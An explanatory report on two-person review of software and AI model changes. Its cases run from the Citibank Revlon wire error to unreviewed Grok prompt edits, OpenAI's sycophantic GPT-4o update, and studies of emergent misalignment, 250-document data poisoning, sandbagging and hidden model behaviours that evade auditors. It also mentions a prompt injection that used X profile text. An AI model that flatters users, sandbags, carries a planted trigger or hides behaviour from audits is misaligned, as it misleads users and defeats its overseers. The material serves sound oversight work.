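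Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker errs in 1% of transactions and that the checker and approver each miss 10% of errors independently. Then

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

so only 0.01% of transactions go through with an error. Now suppose that one in ten of the maker's errors comes from a false belief that all three people share. Those errors, in 0.1% of transactions, all get through. Together with the few ordinary errors that both reviewers miss, they raise the total to about 0.11%, or 11 times the original estimate. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same belief would hardly reduce it.

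A useful additional check would therefore have had to use different information. Even someone who didn't know how Flexcube worked could have compared the total of the outgoing wires with the $7.8 million Citibank intended to pay. The maker noticed the discrepancy during a routine review the next morning. The approver was so sure the entry had been correct that he at first suspected a software fault.

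### Who could keep the money

Citibank sent recall notices, and many recipients returned the money, about $385 million in total according to midpage (2022), a summary of the appeal case. Investment managers for other lenders refused to return roughly $500 million, and Citibank sued.

The lenders relied on a rule called discharge for value, which can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it pays a real debt and the creditor did not know about the mistake when the money arrived. Revlon owed the principal, although it was not due until 2023. The payments also matched the amounts owed to the cent.

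Judge Furman ruled for the lenders. He thought it would have been almost irrational for them to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had made an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion. Citibank's reputation therefore weakened its case, because the lenders could say they had trusted the bank to check its payments.

Such mistakes may be less extraordinary than that reasoning suggests. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its author collected them for a brief urging the appeal court not to put finality ahead of fairness, so he had a reason to look for them. With only five cases among an enormous number of transfers, such mistakes are still rare, but a large bank ought to plan for them.

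The appeal court reversed the decision on 8 September 2022 for two independent reasons. The lenders had enough warning signs that they should have investigated, and the debt was not yet due, so they were not yet entitled to the principal. Citibank could therefore recover the disputed money, after two years in court over an error that comparing two totals could have prevented.

Lenders and banks responded partly by changing their contracts, and many new loan agreements explicitly require recipients to return mistaken payments. In October 2020, American regulators fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and internal controls, a much broader complaint than the Revlon transfer.

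Judge Furman had also recommended in his original decision that banks adopt clear standards for the notices they send about payments, according to Faegre Drinker's *Banks Urged to Create Payment Notice Standards After $900M Transfer Error* (2021). If a notice always arrived a set time before the money, a large payment without one would alert the recipient to a possible mistake. This would make an error easier to reverse, but the bank's own staff would still need to notice the wrong amount before the money left.

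## System prompt edits: the unreviewed changes to Grok in 2025

Citibank's reviewers approved the wrong payment because they misunderstood how their software treated three fields. A system prompt edit is easier to review in one respect, because it is written in ordinary sentences. The best-documented cases of unreviewed edits involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. In 2025, xAI disowned three changes to Grok's instructions after they had reached users.

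### A few words that reach every user

Editing a prompt is much quicker than other ways of changing how a model behaves. Anthropic needed far more work in 2024 to build "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its Claude model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. Its staff had to find the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the bridge and amplify them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this work with a prompt edit, which two computer scientists described as the way to change a chatbot's output very fast with no regard for the rest of the system.

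A bad edit is also easy to undo, because the company only has to restore the old text. But it can't take back the answers that users have already read, and on X those answers are public.

A checker can read a changed sentence quickly, but it is much harder to judge how that sentence interacts with the rest of the prompt, which may contain thousands of others. Platformer cites an analysis of a 17,000-word prompt for Claude that contained many snippets added to fix particular problems. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a prompt shows what its developers intend but doesn't establish what the model will do. An instruction's effect can vary with its phrasing, the length of the conversation and the model.

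### February 2025: nobody else was asked

In February 2025, X users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that the employee had come from OpenAI, hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture and had thought the change would help, and that Musk wasn't involved.

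xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working as it should. That seems generous. Members of the public did the checker's job, but only after the instruction had gone live, and they could do it only because xAI let them see the prompt.

Babuschkin's account is the only evidence of the employee's motive. It does not establish whether xAI required a second person to approve prompt edits at the time or merely expected employees to ask.

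### May 2025: someone got around the review

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of the questions, including ones about a baseball player's salary and the changing name of HBO's streaming service. CNBC tested Grok and got similar answers. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

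xAI published an explanation late the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It didn't name the person, publish the wording or explain how the person had avoided review.

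The missing explanation matters because different failures need different remedies. The person may have been able to edit the live prompt directly, in which case review was customary but not enforced. He may have approved his own request from a second account, or turned off the approval requirement, as a supervisor could in the Federal Reserve's wire transfer program. Or a colleague may have approved the edit without reading it, although "circumvented" would not normally describe that.

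Outsiders tried to fill the gaps, but Grok's answers contradicted each other. CNBC received a reply that nobody had programmed Grok to promote the claim, while Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reported the opposite answer. Another reply included the alleged instruction to reflect the claim "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports this wording with a warning that language models often make things up. The wording fits what Grok did, but any plausible invention would fit too, so the match doesn't confirm that the instruction was real.

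Computer scientist Riedl told 404 Media, for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, that nobody makes a chatbot bring up one topic so persistently by accident. This is persuasive evidence that the topic was chosen deliberately, but the person who made the edit may not have wanted it to appear in answers about baseball. Some people suspected Musk, who often posts similar claims about South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* (2025) noted that the edit happened in the early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, but acknowledged that there was no proof he was involved.

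Grok also expressed scepticism that month about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the 14 May edit was responsible.

### July 2025: old instructions arrived through the software

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI openly changed Grok's published prompt. According to PolitiFact, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, sometimes without prompting from users. Members of Congress later wrote that it had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

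Many outsiders blamed the new lines. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), instead blamed an update to software "upstream" of the bot and said the language model itself was not at fault. According to the company, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July the update unexpectedly added retired instructions to what Grok received. These were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

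*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page with a copy of xAI's full statement, lists eleven added instructions. xAI's engineers used ablation, removing lines and rerunning the bot to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said the three together led Grok to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

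xAI's account is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the lines added over the holiday weekend. After the posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, which suggests that it didn't regard the line as harmless. Similar wording was nonetheless in the prompt for the newer Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

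xAI also said that it normally tests changes to the bot before release, including how its prompt works with the range of personalities on X. The update must either have skipped those tests or passed them, and xAI didn't say which. Nor did it say whether a second engineer had approved the code. A rule covering only edits to the prompt file might not have applied, because on xAI's account the new instructions came from a software update.

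### The edits xAI meant to make

The New York Times later tested how much xAI's ordinary prompt edits changed Grok's answers. Its reporters gave Grok prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. On 8 July Grok answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite, and three days later it answered that there were only two.

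These edits were deliberate, and some followed public complaints by Musk, who probably didn't need anyone's permission. They show that a few authorised words can greatly change a model's answers, although Grok's still leaned left on some social questions.

Later problems with Grok had other apparent causes. In August 2026, users got it to repeat abusive text about Musk by putting the text in their X profiles and asking Grok to read it out. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes this as smuggling instructions into material the model processes, which requires no access to the system prompt. Later that month, Grok gave nonsensical answers because of what The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) called a technical glitch.

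A more serious dispute concerns instructions that the company may have approved. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, in November 2026. Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's system instructions did too little to restrict sexual content and were too permissive about requests involving minors. SpaceX's AI division replied that such content was unacceptable and that it had strengthened its protections, according to *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026). MadRobot's blog post *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico's lawsuit also claims the companies ignored warnings from staff. If New Mexico is right, staff noticed a danger but could not stop it. No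 court had ruled on these allegations when the reports appeared.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to:

1. add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
2. publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change
3. set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

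**Compulsory review.** xAI's statements don't describe the new checks. The statement about the July failure mentioned only additional "pre-release processes". On 21 July 2025, members of both houses of Congress asked Musk what the checks were, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

No further unauthorised prompt edit at xAI has become public since May 2025. This is mildly encouraging, but a subtler edit might have gone unnoticed, and the company would not have to announce one it caught.

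Some former employees have criticised the company's attitude to safety. Liberal.gr's *xAI* reported in February 2026 that one source had told The Verge that safety was a dead area at xAI. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued in June 2026, claiming that xAI dismissed him for raising concerns about Grok. These accounts don't show whether the software now blocks an unapproved edit, but if they are accurate, a checker at xAI might have hesitated to refuse one.

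xAI at first kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts, though incompletely. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people who are politically correct had never appeared in the published history, so anyone who read the public file on 8 July would have seen the wrong instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he attributed such gaps to a manual process and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

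In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading models. However, the institute's list of published prompts doesn't include those for Grok's "personas", characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that these prompts had become visible through Grok's website. One instructed the chatbot to convince users that conspiracy theories were true.

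xAI seems to have stopped publishing its prompts soon afterwards. A September 2026 copy of the company's GitHub page, by then under the name SpaceXAI, shows that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, while other projects on the page had been updated in September 2026. xAI was still announcing new Grok products, so it very likely changed some prompts in those ten months without updating the published copies.

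Grok's July failure came less than two months after xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI said technical staff monitored the bot, but by its own account it noticed the bad answers only on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon. Even if a team was watching all night, xAI took more than three hours to stop the problem after noticing it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI that evening credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly.

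HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας* reports that the Washington Post later found xAI's safety team had consisted of only a few people. Keeping just one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 42 hours a week each, though monitoring staff could have belonged to another team.

### A reviewed edit that made Claude worse at coding

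Anthropic had a different kind of problem in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic's staff had made all three deliberately, and the model's weights had not changed.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
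|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt limits on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic intended the prompt edit to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The edit limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company withdrew the edit immediately.

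A drop that small is difficult to detect. Suppose that a model solves 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If a company tries each prompt on 100 separate tasks, the typical chance variation in the difference between the scores is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.67 × 0.33/100) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points, which would easily hide the real drop of 3 points. With 2,000 tasks per prompt, it falls to about 1.5 points, and the drop starts to stand out. Running more kinds of test helps to find weaknesses but also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Anthropic's single bad result is therefore not conclusive, although the drop in both models makes it more credible. Withdrawing the line was cheap, so it made sense not to wait for certainty.

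The deletion of old reasoning was a code change that went wrong despite much more checking. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug got past several human and automated reviews and several kinds of testing. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. More reviewers looking at the same few lines might have missed it too.

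Anthropic shortened the reasoning time deliberately. It knew from its tests that answers would be slightly worse and accepted this in exchange for speed, but users disagreed with the trade-off. A second employee could have questioned that choice, but there was no error for them to catch.

This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the test results. In it, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to make prompt edits easier to review and audit. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it also promised a waiting period and a gradual release, so that a problem would reach fewer users before someone noticed it.

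### What a second reader could have caught

Any colleague willing to object could have caught the February edit to Grok by reading it. It was an instruction for a chatbot advertised as truth-seeking to ignore critics of its owner, and testing would not have made the problem any clearer.

A second person reading the May edit would probably have stopped it too, if xAI described it accurately. xAI already had a review process, but the edit went live without review, so better reviewers would not have helped. xAI needed software that blocked a prompt from loading until a second person had approved that exact text. Even a crude automatic test could have served as a backup. For example, if the edit affected 30% of answers to unrelated questions (an invented figure), a test of ten such questions would have had about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of missing it.

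In July, a reviewer would have needed to see the full prompt as the software assembled it for Grok. The line about offending people might have raised an objection. The lines about matching a post's tone and replying like a human would have looked normal for a social media bot, but they caused trouble when the post was hateful. Ordinary test questions could also have missed this problem. xAI needed to test the full prompt on extremist threads before release, as it did afterwards to check its fix.

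A reader would have had even less reason to object to the Claude Code instruction, since short answers are often better. Only a test of coding ability could show that the length limit hurt performance.

Outsiders can do some of this testing without seeing the prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method that looks for shifts in a model's answers. The researchers wrote a second version of Grok 4's published prompt, biased towards a conservative Christian worldview, and the method appeared to work on this pair as it had on shorter artificial prompts. That is only one realistic example, and the researchers wrote the biased version themselves. The method can also detect changes only in subjects that the questions cover, so political questions would not have revealed that Claude had become slightly worse at programming.

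## Fine-tune merges: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and changes no reviewer can read

A checker can read a system prompt edit and object to it, but a fine-tune merge changes only numbers, so the checker has to infer its effects from other evidence. OpenAI had plenty of such evidence before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and it still released a version that it had to withdraw within days.

### An update that passed its tests

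OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI calls this behaviour "sycophancy". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had prepared several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

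Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward signal scored an honest answer 10 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes narrowed the gap by 4 points. Any one change would leave the honest answer 6 points ahead, but all three together would put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal in roughly this way. Neither account reports an experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time, as xAI did with Grok's instructions.

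OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as ratings and usage, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged it by measures that included those ratings. If flattery earned them in training, it would probably earn them in the test too. The test therefore had the same flaw as the training, much as Citibank's reviewers all held the same belief about one field.

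Expert testers at OpenAI also spent time talking to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the release process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its accounts, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, without naming a person or committee, so it isn't clear whether anyone with doubts had the power to stop the release.

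Requiring a second approval alone would probably have made no difference. The approvers needed a sycophancy test, and they had good reason to ask for one because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy and the new reward signal came from people rating answers to their own questions. An approver who asked what besides a good answer might earn a thumbs-up could have thought of flattery without knowing anything about the weights.

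By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, much longer than editing the prompt.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. This gives the second person more power, though it may delay harmless updates. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine, so it is hard to tell how strong a warning their remarks were in April.

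### Why the weights cannot be reviewed

Comparing two checkpoints gives a reviewer a long list of small numerical differences. One weight might go from 0.0132 to 0.0129, and nobody can say what that does to the model's answers, because each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many behaviours.

Even a small add-on is unreadable. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, for each large grid *W* that it modifies. A merge multiplies the thin grids together and adds the result, sometimes with a scaling factor, to the original:

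new *W* = *W* + *BA*.

Suppose that *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If the thin grids are 32 numbers wide, together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288 numbers. After the merge, all 67 million weights in *W* may be slightly different, and a large model has hundreds of grids like *W*. A person reading the numbers could not tell an add-on that improves spelling from one that makes the model deceitful.

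Software can detect some patterns in weight changes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret changes, point out that crude tampering is fairly easy to find, because weights set to zero are obvious and random noise makes the model measurably worse. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, describe a subtler method that compares the overall direction of a weight change with a direction already associated with bad behaviour. This method requires an example of the bad behaviour, and the evidence for it comes only from models with about 7 billion weights.

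So the checker has to judge the merge from its training data, code, stated purpose and test results. Experiments since 2025 show that each of these can be misleading.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, recounts that the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training examples shows the wider misbehaviour.

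Betley's team also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the context in which the assistant supplied it seemed to matter.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still alarming for a model that only learned to write bad code, but a checker who saw only the eight questions would have overestimated the damage.

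*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance, had effects similar to those of training on insecure code. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have these effects.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They trained each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, using different random settings, and compared the answers to 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two open models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so once.

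They also tested checkpoints saved during training. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, and on average the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the full skill at writing insecure code. For one large model, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. Two merges made from the same data can therefore differ greatly in safety depending on when the maker stopped training, and a checker who reads only the data would miss the difference.

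Fine-tuning on harmless data can also lead to misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes one model that researchers trained on aesthetic preferences and another that they trained on scatological ones. For the first model, 54 of 918 coherent answers counted as misaligned (5.9%), and for the second, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). Another team had found a rate of about 4% after training on insecure code.

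The harmless training may have weakened the models' good behaviour, or the test may count merely strange answers as misaligned, and these two explanations of the results would call for different responses. Nearly a quarter of the first model's 1,200 answers were too incoherent to include, which suggests that training had damaged it more generally. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A checker should therefore give the original model the same test, compare the totals and read some of the failed answers.

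### Clean results from a faulty model

The 2026 results described so far are partly reassuring, because they make emergent misalignment look less common and easier to avoid. Dubiński and colleagues found something more worrying for a reviewer when they trained models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then asked them both ordinary questions and questions resembling the harmful training examples.

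In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it was instructed to answer in a format that resembled code. A checker who asked only the ordinary questions would have seen almost no misaligned answers.

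Further training may hide the problem instead of removing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers trained models alternately on good and bad data, and 40 good examples greatly reduced misalignment. But Dubiński's team trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and these models could still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

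The educational examples had a similar weakness. After training on them, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, behaved in misaligned ways when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. The original experiment had not tried such questions.

These were small, artificial experiments, and a large share of the data was harmful. They still give a practical reason to show the checker the training data. A checker who knows that the data included fish recipes can ask about fishing, which a table of standard scores alone would give them no reason to do.

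### How little bad data is needed

An attacker who can add documents to the training data may not need to add many. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The models otherwise wrote normally.

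The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted documents, not their share. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-weight models, the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where models learned to obey harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to whether they learned this. A maker therefore can't dismiss a few hundred suspicious examples just because the dataset is huge.

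The result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not show that a planted behaviour would survive the full training that companies give a model before release. Extra clean training slowly weakened one of the behaviours they tested. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so applying the figure of 250 to the biggest models is an extrapolation.

The fixed number is still bad news for spot checks. Suppose that 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are bad and a checker reads 500 at random. The chance of seeing none of the bad ones is about

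(1 − 0.0025)^500 ≈ 0.29.

If the dataset grows to a million examples and the number of bad ones stays the same, the chance rises to about 88%. This assumes the checker would recognise a bad example on sight. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge had exact information about how an attack worked and still failed to pick out the planted examples.

Software can examine every example, but it has to be extremely accurate. If 250 bad documents are enough and a filter removes 99.9% of them, an attacker would need to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training text. A stricter filter would also throw away more good data.

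They suspect that companies vet the data for later stages of training less carefully than text from the public web, because most of that data comes from private sources. Much of the danger at those stages comes from insiders, who can see how the filters work. So the report recommends requiring more than one person to authorise changes to the datasets, the filters and the final model. The checker's review of the data would be worthless if the maker alone could replace it afterwards.

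### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues used an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. Because the first team knows the right answer, researchers can measure how well the audit works. Normally nobody knows the right answer, which makes audits hard to validate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this as one of the main problems with audits, along with the amount of researchers' time they take.

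*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which one team prepared five models for another to audit. Two of the models were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were not, but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

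With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two out of five right, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate a general error rate, and the opposing team was trying hard to fool the auditors, unlike most employees who propose a fine-tune merge. But the false accusations would be a problem in any company, because colleagues will soon stop trusting a checker who keeps rejecting good merges.

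The game did produce one useful technique. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it worked better for countering sandbagging than for detecting it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with an AI model as the auditor. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or a habit of deferring to users. Most rarely admitted to it when asked. The auditor could question a model at length and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

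Using conversation alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts for the auditor. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well overall, although some helped with certain models. Results also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, but the tool gave little help with the most resistant of the models trained on examples of it.

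A company's checker might do better than this auditor, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the auditor had the advantage of knowing that every model was hiding something, and it needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. A checker reviewing an ordinary merge doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Auditors do better when the model isn't trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. An accidental fault like GPT-4o's flattery is probably closer to this case, because nothing in the training taught the model to conceal it.

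Outsiders have found gaps in audits of real models too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also worried that the model might act differently when it recognised a test. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was unsure whether current assessments alone could reliably catch a misaligned leading model a year later. A passed audit should make a checker more confident, but it can't replace examining the training data.

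### A review file for one merge

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to authorise a model before it goes into use, and keeping a log of who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Without a record of the intended behaviour, a checker can't tell whether what the model does is deliberate or a side effect.

Suppose that a company wants its coding assistant to write better database queries. An engineer trains it on 20,000 examples and asks to merge the result. The review file might look like this:

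| Subject | What the maker submits | What the checker does independently |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Better database queries, no other intended change" | Lists likely side effects before looking at the results |
| Data | All 20,000 examples, with the source of each and every edit | Searches the full set with software and reads a random sample |
| Training | Code, settings, starting checkpoint and all saved checkpoints | Repeats the training from the submitted data and compares behaviour |
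| Tests | All results for the old and new models, including bad ones | Reruns key tests and adds some the maker has not seen |
| Human opinion | Testers' comments in their own words | Talks to any tester who had doubts |

The checker needs access to the files themselves, because a maker who chose the data sample or copied out the scores could leave out problematic examples or results, by accident or on purpose. The file must also identify the exact checkpoint under review, so that the company can later confirm that users are getting that checkpoint.

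Repeating the training takes a lot of computation for a large model but may take little for a small add-on. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs took only 43 steps. The checker shouldn't expect identical weights, because training usually involves some randomness, but the two versions should behave alike. If the maker's version does something that the repeated one doesn't, the maker may have used data or settings that are missing from the file.

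Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new model solves 78% of database tasks, up from 71%. The checker confirms this and then gives both models 1,000 questions on unrelated subjects. The old model gives 4 harmful answers and the new one gives 19. The typical chance variation in the difference is

√(0.004 × 0.996/1,000 + 0.019 × 0.981/1,000) ≈ 0.0048,

or about 0.5 percentage points. The actual difference is 1.5 points, roughly three times as large, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The checker refuses the merge, although it does exactly what the maker said it would.

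The maker can submit an earlier checkpoint instead of starting again, and does so. That checkpoint solves 77% of the database tasks, which keeps six of the seven points of improvement, and gives 5 harmful answers, about as many as the old model.

The checker then asks 300 questions that resemble the training data, for example by requesting ordinary advice in the form of a database query. None of the answers is harmful. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be about 5% (0.99^300), so the rate is probably below that. But if 1 answer in 10,000 were harmful, the checker would still see none 97% of the time, and a service that gives a million such answers a day would give about 100 harmful ones. The company therefore needs to watch the model after release, and could release it to a small group of users first.

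The checker should refuse a merge, even without proof of harm, if part of the data has no known source, if repeating the training gives a noticeably different model, or if the maker can't explain a large change outside the stated purpose. Otherwise, a maker could get a merge approved by supplying too little information for anyone to find a fault.

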